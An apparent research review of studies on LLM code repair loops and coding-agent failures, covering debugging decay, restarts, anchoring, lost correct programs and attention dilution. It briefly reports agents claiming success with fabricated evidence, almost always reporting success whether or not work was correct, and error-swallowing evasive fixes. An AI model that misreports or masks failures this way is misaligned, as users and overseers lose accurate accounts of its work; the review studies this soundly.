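3. If every test passes, the loop ends. Otherwise, the software trims the error message to its relevant parts.
4. The model receives the problem, its last program and the error, and writes a new version.

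The loop allows up to five repairs, and at each one the model sees only its latest failed program. Most coding agents keep much more of their history, so they have a better chance of noticing that they have tried something before.

### The Debugging Decay Index

Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, measured how quickly such a loop stops paying off. They ran 18 models on HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short Python problems. For each attempt, they divided the number of problems the model solved by the number still unsolved when the attempt began, a definition they give in the appendix to *The Debugging Decay Index*. They then fitted an exponential curve to the results:

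E(t) = E₀ × e^(−λt)

E(t) is the success rate at attempt t. The first program counts as attempt 0, so E₀ is the success rate before any repair. The decay rate λ is larger for models whose success falls faster. The half-life, after which the success rate has halved, is ln 2 / λ. More generally, the rate has fallen by θ percent after this many attempts:

t(θ) = ln(100 / (100 − θ)) / λ

For qwen2.5-coder, the decay rate λ was 0.4624. Its success rate therefore halves after 0.693 / 0.4624, or about 1.5 attempts, and falls 80% from its initial value after ln 5 / 0.4624, or about 3.5. Adnan and Kuhn round these up to two and four, since attempts are whole numbers, and propose intervening at such points.

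The curve is less exact than it looks because it rests on few problems. Qwen2.5-coder solved about 125 problems with its first program, which left 39. Under the fitted curve, its five repair attempts would fix 48%, 30%, 19%, 12% and 8% of the problems still unsolved at each attempt. That is roughly 19, 6, 3, 1 and 1 problems, so one lucky repair can noticeably change the end of the curve. Adnan and Kuhn rate the fit as excellent for 13 of the 18 models and poor for three, including GPT-4.

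Claude 3.7 Sonnet left too few data points to fit a curve, because it solved 154 HumanEval problems with its first program and the other ten almost immediately afterwards. HumanEval was therefore already too easy to measure decay in a strong model from early 2025.

The first point on the curve also measures a different skill from the others. At attempt 0, the model writes a program from scratch for every problem, and it starts repairing code only at attempt 1. According to the paper's abstract, most models lose 60–80% of their "debugging capability" within two or three attempts, but part of that loss comes from the switch from writing new programs to fixing failed ones.

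### Why falling success does not prove a trap

Each round removes the problems that are easiest for the model, so the remaining ones are harder. The success rate would fall even if the model worked equally well at every attempt.

Suppose a model faces 50 easy problems and 50 hard ones. On each attempt, it has an 80% chance of solving an easy problem and a 10% chance of solving a hard one. These chances never change. The table shows the expected results.

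| Attempt | Easy problems left | Hard problems left | Share of remaining problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50 | 50 | 45% |
| Second | 10 | 45 | 23% |
| Third | 2 | 40.5 | 13% |
| Fourth | 0.4 | 36.5 | 11% |

By the third attempt, the success rate has fallen by 70%, about the loss that Adnan and Kuhn report, even though the model hasn't changed. A decay curve alone can't distinguish this case from one where the model is stuck on its first idea.

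### Fresh starts on the same budget

A better test keeps the number of attempts the same but replaces some repairs with fresh starts. The software discards the failed program and the conversation, and the model begins again from the original problem. If the model then solves more problems, their difficulty can't explain the improvement, because both methods face the same problems.

Adnan and Kuhn tried this with nine of their models. Each model again had six attempts per problem, with a restart once its curve had fallen by either 50% or 80%. For Llama 3.1 8B, the 50% point came after one attempt and the 80% point after two.

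| Model | Repairs only | Restart at 50% loss | Restart at 80% loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.6% | 82.3% | 81.7% |
| Mistral Instruct | 54.3% | 62.8% | 57.3% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 84.1% | 92.1% | 90.2% |
| CodeGemma 7B | 66.5% | 72.0% | 70.1% |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 82.3% | 86.6% | 85.4% |
| Phi-4 14B | 93.3% | 93.9% | 96.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 94.2% | 95.1% | 94.5% |
| Codestral 22B | 89.0% | 88.4% | 91.5% |
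| Devstral 24B | 94.5% | 93.9% | 95.1% |

The gains of 8 to 10 points for the first three models are too large to dismiss, but the smaller changes may be noise. Each problem counts for 0.6 points, so Codestral and Devstral each solved one fewer problem with the early restart. When Adnan and colleagues ran PyCapsule three times on the same benchmark, the standard deviation was between 0.7 and 1.3 points, depending on the model.

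All nine models scored higher with the later restart than with repairs alone. Adnan and Kuhn did not compare their restart points with arbitrary ones, so the results support restarting more strongly than they support the formula for choosing when to restart.

A newer experiment allows a rough estimate of how many failures come from the repair loop and how many from hard problems. Adnan and Kuhn (2026), in *On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures*, ran four Qwen2.5 models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, on three benchmarks. They collected the tasks on which a model had failed its first attempt and all five repairs, and its final code ran without crashing but gave a wrong answer. They then gave the model six independent attempts from scratch at each of these tasks.

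| Benchmark | Tasks the loop had failed | Solved by fresh attempts |
|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench | 1,014 | 227 (22.4%) |
| HumanEval | 40 | 20 (50.0%) |
| LiveCodeBench | 449 | 29 (6.5%) |

The tasks are counted once for each model that failed them. Extra attempts always solve a few more tasks, so the percentages alone don't show that repair was the obstacle. The success rate of single attempts is better evidence. On BigCodeBench, a fresh attempt succeeded 9.4% of the time. If all six attempts succeeded at about that rate, then on the tasks a model solved at all, it succeeded in two or three of the six. A model with that success rate would seldom fail six times in a row by chance, so the repair loop was probably hindering it on many of those tasks.

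The fresh attempts also failed on the other 78% of the BigCodeBench tasks and on nearly all of the LiveCodeBench tasks, which are algorithm puzzles. The simpler explanation there is that the tasks were too hard for the model. A fresh start also can't help much when the model misunderstands the task in the same way each time. Adnan and Kuhn suggest that this is more common in larger models. Fresh attempts solved 26.2% of the remaining BigCodeBench tasks at 7 billion parameters but only 15.9% at 72 billion.

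### How much the error message helps

Wrong answers made up 79% of the failures that remained after repair on BigCodeBench, 93% on LiveCodeBench and all 40 on HumanEval. They are harder to repair than crashes because a crash usually happens near the faulty line, while a wrong answer appears only at the end. The error message then identifies the test that failed, but not the line that caused the error. In the shop example, the message would show 1999.00 where the test expected 19.99, whichever line was at fault.

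Adnan and Kuhn quantify how little a model can learn by guessing. If there are 1,000 equally likely edits and only one is correct, identifying it takes about 10 bits of information. Trying one edit and seeing only whether the test passed provides about 0.011 bits on average, because the edit was already very likely to fail. Real models don't guess blindly, but much of their guidance must then come from their understanding of the task, which may have caused the original error.

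In the repair loop on BigCodeBench, 28% of the models' repairs were identical to the program that had just failed. The figure fell to 8% when the researchers wrote the variables' actual values next to each line of the failed program. A new run of the loop with these annotations solved 299 of the 1,014 tasks (29.5%), compared with 227 (22.4%) for fresh attempts. The paper's abstract gives 26.7% for the annotated runs, which would still put them ahead. On LiveCodeBench, the annotations gave no advantage over fresh attempts.

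### What the failed program does to the next attempt

*Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026) separated the effect of the error message from the effect of trying again. The experiment tested three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder on 378 short Python tasks, with up to eight retries after a failure. In one condition, each retry was a fresh attempt at the original prompt. In a second, which served as a placebo, the model also saw its failed program and a notice that it was wrong. A third added the real test output, and a fourth also told the model to write a diagnosis first.

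| Model size | Fresh attempts | Failed program | Program and test output | Output and diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 74.9% | 68.8% | 68.8% | 68.8% |
| 3 billion | 77.8% | 70.9% | 73.5% | 74.3% |
| 7 billion | 82.0% | 80.2% | 81.0% | 82.8% |

The two smaller models did worse when they could see their failed program. The test output added no detectable benefit over the placebo at any model size. Repair with test output raised the smallest model's success by 12.2 points compared with no retries. Without the test of fresh attempts, that gain could be mistaken for good evidence that the feedback helped.

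Verma attributes the harm to anchoring, in which the model makes small edits to the old program when it needs a different approach. In the conditions that included the failed program, 33% to 68% of retries were nearly identical to the previous attempt, compared with 2% to 14% of fresh attempts. Adding correct solutions to other tasks did not measurably change success, so a longer prompt was not enough to cause the harm.

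The penalty was smaller for stronger models. Across six configurations from two model families, it ranged from 13.8 points for the weakest to 1.9 for the strongest, and its correlation with the model's initial success rate was 0.96. Anchoring was about as strong in the 7-billion-parameter model as in the smaller ones, but it caused a smaller penalty, presumably because the failed programs were closer to correct.

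Arimbur (2026), in *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, found that repair can be a better choice than independent attempts for stronger models. On HumanEval, Llama 3.1 8B solved 76.8% of the problems with up to four repairs and 79.9% with five independent attempts. Repair did better for Llama 3.3 70B (93.3% vs. 90.9%) and Llama 4 Scout (89.6% vs. 86.0%), while Qwen3 32B solved 92.7% with either method. Repair also used fewer tokens for all four models.

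These differences are small, and the comparison isn't quite fair because the repairs used the model's most likely output each time, while the independent attempts used random sampling. Still, both studies suggest that a failed program is a worse starting point for a weak model than for a strong one. The strongest models of late 2026 are far more capable than the ones tested, so we can't assume they have the same problem.

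Across Arimbur's seven models, the first two repairs provided 76% to 95% of the total gain. Gemini 2.5 Flash failed 22 problems at first, repaired 15 of them on the next attempt, and only one more in the following three. Later repairs can still succeed, as when Llama 3.1 8B solved one problem on its third repair after three wrong answers in a row. Llama 4 Maverick failed all five attempts at another problem, producing a wrong answer, an undefined name, two more wrong answers and a timeout.

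### Losing a correct program

All of these experiments stop once the tests pass, so they can't show what further revision would do to a correct program. In *Looping Is Not Reliability*, Gao, Yang and Yang (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B faulty programs for 30 HumanEval tasks and made it revise each one three times, even if it had already found a correct solution. They ran each task five times with each of six kinds of feedback, producing 900 trajectories.

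When the feedback accurately reported the current program's test results, 82.0% of the programs were correct after the first revision, 67.3% after the second, and 69.3% after the third. Over the same three revisions, the share of trajectories that had contained a correct program at some point rose from 82.0% to 85.3%. This means 16% of trajectories contained a correct program at some point but ended with an incorrect one.

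More revision was not always harmful. When the model learned only whether the program had passed, the share of correct programs was 70.0%, 70.0% and 72.0%. An ordinary loop would also stop the first time the program passed. When Gao and colleagues replayed the trajectories and stopped each one as soon as the model said it was finished, 29.5% of the accepted programs were wrong. Requiring the visible tests to pass as well reduced this to 2.4%.

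### Outdated test results

A program can also change after a test run while the old error message stays in the context. In an experiment separate from the 900 trajectories, Gao and colleagues tested what happens when a model treats such a message as a description of the current code. They used 27 tasks, each with one correct and one faulty program, and tested each combination of program and feedback five times.

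Starting from the correct programs, Qwen2.5-14B broke 34 of 135 when it received the test report from the faulty version and 4 of 135 when it received a current report. The 22-percentage-point difference was statistically significant, but with only 27 tasks, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 9 to 37 points. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the counts were 12 and 5, a difference that could be due to chance.

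Some of the harm seems to come from asking a model to revise a program that needs no revision, not only from the false information. When Gao and colleagues replaced the report with neutral text of the same length, the larger model still broke 17 correct programs. It broke 10 when given no test information. The difference between the outdated report and the neutral text was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

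One task shows how an outdated report can bring back an old bug. The program had to encode text by shifting each letter four places along the alphabet, but the faulty version shifted by 12. After receiving the old report, the smaller model changed the correct program's shift back to 12 in all five repetitions. The test's input and expected output were still valid, but the reported failure came from the faulty version. The larger model did not make this mistake, although it broke other programs.

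The experiment presented the old report as current. A coding agent's context usually contains the edit that followed the failed test, so the agent can tell that the result is out of date. Nobody has measured how often agents make this mistake in ordinary sessions. Gao and colleagues also ran agents on 24 bugs from real Python projects, but too few runs finished to show much about whole repositories.

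### Repairs to code that was never broken

In *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026) studied repeated repair without tests. For each of 20 competitive programming problems, they collected 40 human-written C++ programs, some correct and some faulty. Two small models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen2.5-7B, reviewed the programs, fixed any bugs they reported, and then reviewed the results as if for the first time. The prompt said only that the program might or might not contain bugs.

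In one version, the model could replace a single block of code per round, while in the other it rewrote the whole file. The table shows how often one round repaired a faulty program in runs that began with faulty code, and how often one round broke a correct program in runs that began with correct code. The models always produced their most likely output.

| Model and type of edit | Faulty program repaired | Correct program broken |
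|---|---|---|
| Gemini, single block | 2.3% | 29.3% |
| Gemini, whole file | 10.1% | 16.5% |
| Qwen, single block | 0.4% | 42.4% |
| Qwen, whole file | 1.9% | 9.9% |

Each rate applies to a different group of programs, so the overall effect depends on how many are correct at the start. Gao and colleagues give a formula for this. If q is the share of correct programs, α the chance of repairing a faulty one and β the chance of breaking a correct one, then one round changes the share by:

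(1 − q)α − qβ

Another round of review leaves fewer correct programs when q, the share already correct, is greater than α / (α + β). With Gemini's rates for whole-file edits, that threshold is 0.101 / (0.101 + 0.165), or 38%. For single-block edits, it is about 7%. Real rates vary by program and round, so these figures are illustrations, but they show why a tool that can fix bugs may still make a mostly correct codebase worse.

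The reviews often ended in a cycle. In one program, a line calculated the length of part of an address as `l - k + 1`. Gemini argued that the length should be `l - k + 1`, but its edit removed the `+ 1`. In the next round, it objected to `l - k + 1`, but its edit put the `+ 1` back, returning the program to its starting point. Because the model saw no history and always produced its most likely output, it would repeat the same two edits forever. Some cycles alternated between a correct program and a faulty one, so the result depended on when someone stopped the loop.

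Cycles were more common and longer with single-block edits than with whole-file rewrites. Wang-Lin and colleagues suggest that rewriting the whole file lets a model keep the logic consistent, whereas changing one block may require another change elsewhere in the next round. This could also explain what happened with the shop's formatter, where a repair for the invoices created a new fault in the receipts. The explanation remains a hypothesis because the two methods also differed in other ways, such as how many bugs the model could fix at once.

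The researchers also found a pattern in Qwen's internal activity that distinguished programs it judged faulty from those it judged correct. When they pushed the activity towards "correct", the model stopped editing. This preserved every correct program but left every faulty one unrepaired, so the intervention did not make the model better at identifying bugs.

The models were small and had no tests or memory, so the rates don't transfer to a modern coding agent. The conditions are closer to those created when a user repeatedly asks for bug checks, using a new session each time, and accepts every suggestion.

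### A repair that removed a guarantee

*Can Vibe Coding Beat Graduate CS Students?* (Danassis and Goel, 2025) describes a case in which a repair damaged the logic of a whole algorithm. The study compared programs by language models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.1 and DeepSeek R1, with programs by students in a tournament of simulated delivery companies. While preparing the entries, the researchers sometimes returned the same error, such as an exceeded time limit, to a model 5 to 15 times without getting a working repair. The only solution they found was to start again from scratch. They did not count these cases, but they encountered them mostly with Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek.

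Before the tournament, the models had a simpler problem, planning the cheapest route for a known list of deliveries. The prompt called for A*, a standard search algorithm, and stressed that its heuristic had to be admissible. Three of the four models broke this requirement on their first attempt.

A* builds routes step by step and always extends the partial route with the lowest estimated total cost:

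f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

Here, n is the point the route has reached, g(n) is the cost so far, and h(n) is the heuristic, an estimate of the remaining cost. The heuristic is admissible if it never exceeds the true remaining cost.

A* is guaranteed to find a lowest-cost route if its heuristic never overestimates the remaining cost. Suppose A* is about to return a complete route with a cost of 10. Every unfinished route on its list has an estimated total cost of at least 10, or A* would have extended that one first. Because the heuristic never overestimates, the true total cost of each unfinished route is also at least 10, so none can have a lower cost than the route A* returns.

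Now suppose one unfinished route has cost 3 so far and needs 5 more, for a true total of 8. An admissible heuristic puts the remaining cost at 5 or less, so the estimated total is at most 8 and A* continues with this route before accepting the one that costs 10. An inadmissible heuristic might put the remaining cost at 9, for an estimated total of 12. A* then returns the route that costs 10 without finishing the better one.

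One Claude program started with an admissible heuristic but did not find the optimal route. The researchers told the model that the result was not optimal and asked it to fix the bugs, without saying where they were. The model replaced the heuristic with an inadmissible one. The original heuristic was already admissible, as the instructions required, so the fault probably lay elsewhere, perhaps in how the program calculated path costs or tracked routes. The change violated that instruction and gave the program a second way to miss the optimal route.

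Some systems add a separate step to the loop to decide whether a failure calls for a new plan or a correction to the code. Here, the plan was sound and the code needed correcting. Ordinary tests might have missed the mistake, because A* with an inadmissible heuristic can still find the optimal route on many small maps.

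## How agents find the right code and still get the overall logic wrong

Unlike in the repair experiments on short programs, an agent working in a repository has to find the faulty code, work out why it fails, and change everything the cause affects. Mistakes at different steps can look the same from the outside.

Suppose the shop's invoice code sends cents to the formatter in two places, once for each item and once for the total. An agent that edits the formatter is working in the wrong place. An agent that edits the invoice code but blames rounding has found the right place but misidentified the cause. If the agent realises that the formatter expects dollars but divides by 100 only for the items, it has identified the cause but not finished the fix. A full set of tests would fail in all three cases, so the pass rate can't distinguish them.

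To tell such failures apart, researchers read the trajectories or compare them with the reference patch, the fix that the project's own developers made.

### How often agents reach the right code

Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), most of them at AWS AI Labs, made this comparison for 16,758 trajectories in *Coherence Collapse*. They tested GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and five Qwen3 models in up to three scaffolds (SWE-agent, OpenHands and LiveSWEAgent). The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified and from PolyBench Verified, which has 382 tasks in Python, Java, JavaScript and TypeScript. Columbia University hosts DAPLab's summary of the paper.

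For each failed run, software checked whether the agent had opened at least half of the files in the reference patch, read at least half of the functions, and edited at least half of them. The table gives the share of failed SWE-agent runs that met all three conditions.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | PolyBench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 68.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 69.1% | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 66.8% | 21.1% |
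| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 66.7% | 25.1% |
| Qwen3 235B | 64.7% | 24.7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 37.6% | 12.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 45.5% | 0.0% |

The paper's main claim is that capable models edit the correct functions in 60–69% of their failures. This holds for SWE-bench Verified, but on PolyBench the same models usually failed earlier, often without reading the right functions. Reference patches also change 2.1 functions on average, and an agent that edits only one of two still counts as having edited the correct functions. Some of these failures may therefore be incomplete changes.

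Older agents also tended to find the right files, even when their patches failed. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues, 2025) compared 2,210 patches with their reference patches. The agents were OpenHands and SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet models, and Prometheus with GPT-4o or Devstral Medium. On SWE-bench Verified, 59% to 67% of the failed patches changed every file in the reference patch. On SWE-bench Lite, another set of GitHub issues, 72% to 81% did.

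The two studies disagree about how often successful patches change the same functions as the reference patch. Majgaonkar and colleagues found that only 28% to 32% of successful patches on SWE-bench Verified changed every function in the reference patch. In Kim and colleagues' data, more than 90% of successful runs changed at least four-fifths of those functions. The difference between "every" and "at least four-fifths" is too small to explain this gap, so the two teams probably identified functions differently, which makes the file-level results safer to rely on.

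Coding agents can find the right file and still fail to make a small fix. *Beyond Resolution Rates* covers 9,374 trajectories from 19 agents running on 14 models, including Claude, GPT and Kimi K2. No agent solved any of 12 tasks that needed at most ten changed lines in one file, though human annotators had estimated that each would take under an hour. The best-performing agents found the right file in all 12 and edited it in 10.

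One of the 12 was a bug in Matplotlib, a plotting library that doubles a figure's resolution on high-density screens. Saving a figure stored the doubled value, so each cycle of saving and loading doubled it again. The reference fix is three lines, but writing it requires knowing that the library keeps the original resolution in a separate attribute.

### What agents do after they get there

Kim and colleagues classified the 914 SWE-agent failures on SWE-bench Verified that met all three conditions. A program assigned the labels based on how closely the agent's edits resembled the reference patch and how often the agent edited the right file.

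| Label | Share of the 914 failures |
|---|---|
| Thrashing: three or more edits to the right file, without converging on the fix | 29.1% |
| Near-correct, then corrupted: an edit close to the reference patch, later lost or damaged | 10.6% |
| Semantic error: the right location with the wrong repair logic | 33.0% |
| Wrong function in the right file | 17.6% |
| Incomplete fix or missed edge case | 7.9% |
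| No edit to the right file | 1.8% |

"Coherence collapse" is the paper's term for the first two rows together, which make up 39.7%. The last row and the "wrong function" row conflict with the earlier check, which found that all these runs edited the right functions. One of the two procedures must have misclassified some runs.

The thrashing label is also broader than it sounds. The paper describes these runs as ones where none of the edits remained in the final patch, but the published rule doesn't check that. An agent that built a reasonable but different repair over three edits could get the same label if its patch failed.

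In one run, GPT-5 found the right function but got the logic wrong while fixing a bug in Django, a web framework that was misreading two-digit years in dates. The agent first replaced the year calculation with code for months and days, then reworked the year code without the logic the fix needed. Its next two edits failed because the text they were meant to replace had already changed. The agent gave up on that file, and its final patch changed an unrelated file.

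The near-correct cases are better established, although only 30 of the 97 closely matched the reference patch. Five differed from it only in spacing and passed the full tests when the researchers ran them. In one of these, Qwen3 32B wrote the correct fix for another Django bug at step 34. Fourteen steps later, it tried to make the same fix again with a larger edit, which deleted a neighbouring line that the program needed. The final patch contained only a script for reproducing the bug.

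Gao and colleagues measured this same loss of a correct program in short tasks, and here it occurs in whole repositories. *Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (Bouzenia and Pradel, 2025) had already described a similar case. RepairAgent, running on GPT-3.5, had a plausible fix by its fifth iteration, submitted an empty edit while trying to improve it, and continued until iteration 38.

Coherence collapse was the largest group overall, but semantic errors were slightly more common for the strongest models, GPT-5 (34.2% against 33.3%) and GPT-5 mini (32.1% against 31.2%). Semantic errors were also slightly more common on PolyBench (33.9% against 32.3%), although the paper's text describes coherence collapse as the largest group there too.

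Thrashing rose from 10.5% of failures in the shortest quarter of runs to 52.9% in the longest. This is weak evidence that long contexts cause thrashing, since repeated edits also make a run longer. The near-correct cases stayed at about 10% to 11% at all lengths, so context length is a poor explanation for them.

### First diagnoses that agents do not revise

A semantic-error label does not show why the agent chose the wrong repair. *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examined the records of 150 issues that at least one of three tools had failed to solve. The tools were OpenHands, Anthropic's Tools + Claude, and Agentless, which follows a fixed sequence of steps. All three used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Two annotators labelled each case, with agreement scores of 0.72 to 0.77, and the study recorded 342 failures.

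Some agents fixated on the place where the error appeared. In SymPy, a mathematics library, a function crashed because it received an empty list. The agent patched that function, but the mistake was in the function that called it, which should have checked for the empty list.

Others made evasive repairs, like those in the public bug reports. In one Django task, two ways of limiting a database query conflicted and raised an error. The agent wrapped the line in code that ignored any error, which stopped the crash without resolving the conflict. Agents also made incomplete repairs, such as changing a child class but not its parent. Some kept producing nearly identical patches with renamed variables.

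Majgaonkar and colleagues describe a case in which a wrong diagnosis led to a local-fix trap. SymPy gave a wrong answer when dividing polynomials, and OpenHands and Prometheus both blamed the handling of symbolic values. When their edits caused new errors, both agents tried to fix them with more code and did not revisit their first hypothesis. OpenHands's patch passed its own tests but failed the benchmark's division test. SWE-agent examined the division itself and solved the task.

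In Liu, Liu and colleagues' study, about half of the two agentic tools' failures included a problem in the cycle of testing and revising. For OpenHands, such problems appeared in 27% of failures on easy tasks and 64% on hard ones, but the sample had only 20 hard issues.

Bouzenia and Pradel labelled how each step related to the next in 120 trajectories from RepairAgent, AutoCodeRover and OpenHands, and found a similar pattern. In RepairAgent's failed runs, 11.3% of consecutive actions repeated the previous one, compared with 5.3% in its successful runs. OpenHands and AutoCodeRover sometimes produced several fixes in a row without testing any of them. There were only about ten successful runs per agent, so these associations should be checked in larger samples.

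Newer work supports the 2025 findings on repeated edits and on failure after reaching the right file, but complicates the finding that failed runs are longer. *Beyond Resolution Rates* reproduces that pattern across one agent's runs on different tasks, but when different agents attempt the same task, the successful runs are longer. The older result is therefore at least partly due to hard tasks, which lead to both longer runs and more failures. This doesn't mean that extra steps help, because the agents that take more steps may also be better ones.

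### When the decisive error happens

In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to determine when the decisive mistake occurred in each failed run. They studied 1,184 failed and 610 successful runs on 89 tasks from Terminal-Bench, which tests work at the command line. The runs used seven models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2, each in three scaffolds. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, and two people then reviewed every failed run. The reviewers' agreement was high, at 0.83 for causes and at least 0.94 for timing, but starting from the same draft labels may have raised it.

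The median failed run lasted 27 steps. The decisive error came at a median of step 7, and the run became "locked in" around step 12, meaning that the agent did not successfully recover after that point. If there was a visible sign of failure, it first appeared around step 16. In 39% of failed runs, the error and the lock-in happened on the same step.

In one run, GPT-5 tried to enter a code repository at step 2. The command failed silently, and the agent assumed it had worked. It built an entire website in the wrong directory and saw no error until step 23, when Git reported that there was no repository. The annotators put the lock-in at step 6. "Locked in" describes what the agent went on to do. The task may still have been solvable, since the agent could in principle have moved the files at step 23.

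The most common decisive error (30.7%) was a false premise, meaning an unverified assumption about the task or its environment. Another 14.9% were instruction deviations, in which the agent neglected a stated requirement.

Most agents kept working after the lock-in. The table groups the runs by what the agent spent most of its remaining steps on.

| Behaviour after lock-in | Share of failed runs | Share of wasted steps | Median steps left |
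|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired the wrong problem | 24% | 39% | 21 |
| Repeated the same approach | 15% | 29% | 17 |
| Ran checks that could not change the result | 28% | 15% | 9 |
| Claimed success with fabricated evidence | 15% | 13% | 8 |
| Gave up quickly | 18% | 4% | 2 |

The first two rows are close to the local-fix trap and account for 68% of the wasted steps.

In about 430 of the successful runs (71%), the agent had corrected at least one error. If every failed run also contained an error, roughly 27% of runs with an error succeeded. The errors varied in severity, so this is only a rough guide to an agent's chances after a serious one.

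Agents responded to at least one error signal in 92% of successful runs, but did so before lock-in in only 37% of failed runs. Zhao and colleagues conclude that recovery depends on acting on the signals. That is plausible, but the comparison favours successful runs because they have no lock-in, which gives the agent more time to respond.

### A rule that the agent understood but its code broke

An agent can state a requirement correctly and still fail to implement it. In *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?*, Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran (2026) gave GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 office tasks in Odoo, a system for managing orders, stock and staff. The agents worked by writing and running scripts.

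One task required the agent to order only from American vendors. Each vendor's record included an address and a country code, but the agent looked for words in the name. Its filter began like this, and continued with other words such as "Catalyst":

```python
is_american = "American" in vendor.name or "Northern" in vendor.name
```

The variable's name shows that the agent was trying to apply the right rule. But the code would accept a Canadian firm called Northern Timber and reject a Texan one called Lone Star Lumber. Any later step that relies on `is_american` inherits the mistake, so the agent could correctly choose the cheapest vendor on the list and still order from the wrong country. The filtering step would still count as done in a plan compliance score.

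Odoo would have reported a misspelt field name, but it could not detect that this filter was meant to select American firms. Ivanov and colleagues found that agents almost always reported success, whether or not their solution was correct. The case illustrates how this failure works, but the researchers don't say which model wrote the filter or how often agents took such shortcuts.

In another of their cases, an agent had to dispose of water-damaged circuit boards and assumed, without evidence, that they were in a fridge, when they were actually in the warehouse. It correctly searched for a location called "Fridge", found nothing, and concluded that someone had already thrown the boards away.

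### What hindsight cannot prove

Annotators who know that a run failed can usually find a mistake to blame. To show that the mistake mattered, they need to know whether similar mistakes occur in successful runs and whether correcting this one would have changed the result.

In *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested both points on 400 runs of SWE-bench Pro tasks. The runs used two DeepSeek and two Qwen models, the newest from September 2026. GPT-5.6 Luna extracted every checkable claim about the task from the agents' written reasoning, roughly 191 per run. An agent using the same model then checked the claims against the original code and documentation, without seeing whether the run had succeeded.

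At least 9.6% of the agents' claims were false. The agents understood the request better than the code, since 5.5% of their claims about requirements were false, compared with 13.5% of their claims about existing code. But 96.7% of successful runs also contained a false claim, so finding one in a failed run does little to explain why it failed.

The researchers then traced the defects in the 188 failed patches by hand and linked 127 of them to false claims. In one patch, the agent had written that the existing code handled the email field of every item, but that code handled only the first two items. The researchers corrected the false claims and replayed runs from just before the agent submitted its patch. The agent fixed the linked defect in 89.0% of cases.

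This is much stronger evidence than a label, but a correction also works as a hint, so an agent told what the code really does might fix the defect even if the false claim hadn't caused it. Correcting all the linked claims solved only 11.7% of the failed tasks, because other defects remained or the tests didn't cover the behaviour the agent had fixed. Many failed runs may therefore have no single decisive error.

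Kim and colleagues ran a similar test for location. Whenever GPT-5 opened a file in the reference patch, it received an automatic message confirming that the file was relevant. Success on SWE-bench Verified rose from 66.0% to 70.6%, a net gain equal to about one in seven of the earlier failures. Uncertainty about location therefore accounts for some failures, but most remained even with the confirmations. The messages could not help when GPT-5 never opened the right file.

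A mistake that is obvious in hindsight may also be hard to spot during the run. Zhao and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the opening part of a run and asked whether it was already locked in. The model caught 18.2% of the locked-in runs when given only the task's name, and 28.8% when also given its main requirements.

*Poison Valleys* (2026) avoids some of the guesswork by starting with a chosen misconception at a chosen stage of the repair and following its effects into the code.

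## Explanations of the failures and the tests of each

Knowing which step ruined a run doesn't explain why the model took it. Researchers have proposed five main causes:

- Early instructions lose influence as the context grows.
- A model's own errors make further errors more likely.
- Models commit to an answer early and do not recover.
- Training rewards passing tests more than keeping rules.
- Habits from training override the procedure in the prompt.

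More than one explanation can apply in the same session, and several predict the same behaviour, such as breaking more rules late in a session. The best tests change only the supposed cause, but most of them used conversations or simple puzzles, so applying their results to coding agents involves some conjecture.

### Early instructions lose influence

Language models rely on a mechanism called attention. To generate each new token, the model combines information from all the earlier tokens. It gives each one a weight, and the weights add up to 1. If every token had the same weight, instructions of P tokens followed by t other tokens would have this share:

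share = P / (P + t)

One hypothesis is that agents break early rules more often as the context grows because those rules get a smaller share of the model's attention. If attention were spread evenly, a 500-token configuration file would get half of it after another 500 tokens, but only 1% after another 49,500. Real models spread attention unevenly and can give a distant rule a large weight when it is relevant, but the hypothesis assumes that dilution still has an effect.

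Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other for eight rounds. Each copy's system prompt gave it a standing instruction, such as "Always reply in French", and the researchers checked after each round whether it still complied. LLaMA2-chat-70B drifted significantly from its instructions and gradually adopted those of the other chatbot. In a smaller model from the same family, the system prompt's share of attention fell over the conversation, dropping sharply between turns but staying nearly level while the model wrote a reply. This pattern doesn't fit the explanation that the share falls simply because the conversation gets longer.

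This was only a correlation, so Li and colleagues also increased the model's attention to the system prompt. At one setting, their method would raise a 4% share of attention to 20%. The model then followed its instructions better but scored somewhat lower on a general knowledge test. However, extra attention might improve instruction-following even if fading attention had not caused the drift.

Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, measured fading inside the model. Xiang gave a model two different prompts, sometimes only one word apart, and followed both with the same human-written text. Any remaining difference in the model's internal state had to come from the prompts. In the last layer measured in Pythia-160m, a very small open model, the difference shrank with the number of tokens t after the prompt, roughly in proportion to:

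t^(−0.65)

If t grows 64-fold, about 7% of the difference remains. Xiang then cancelled the dilution by increasingly boosting attention to the prompt as the text grew. This changed the exponent from −0.65 to −0.25, which would leave about 35% of the difference after the same growth. An equally strong placebo boost changed it only to −0.53, which would leave about 11%. This is good evidence that dilution causes much of the fading in this model. Both boosts also made the model worse at predicting text.

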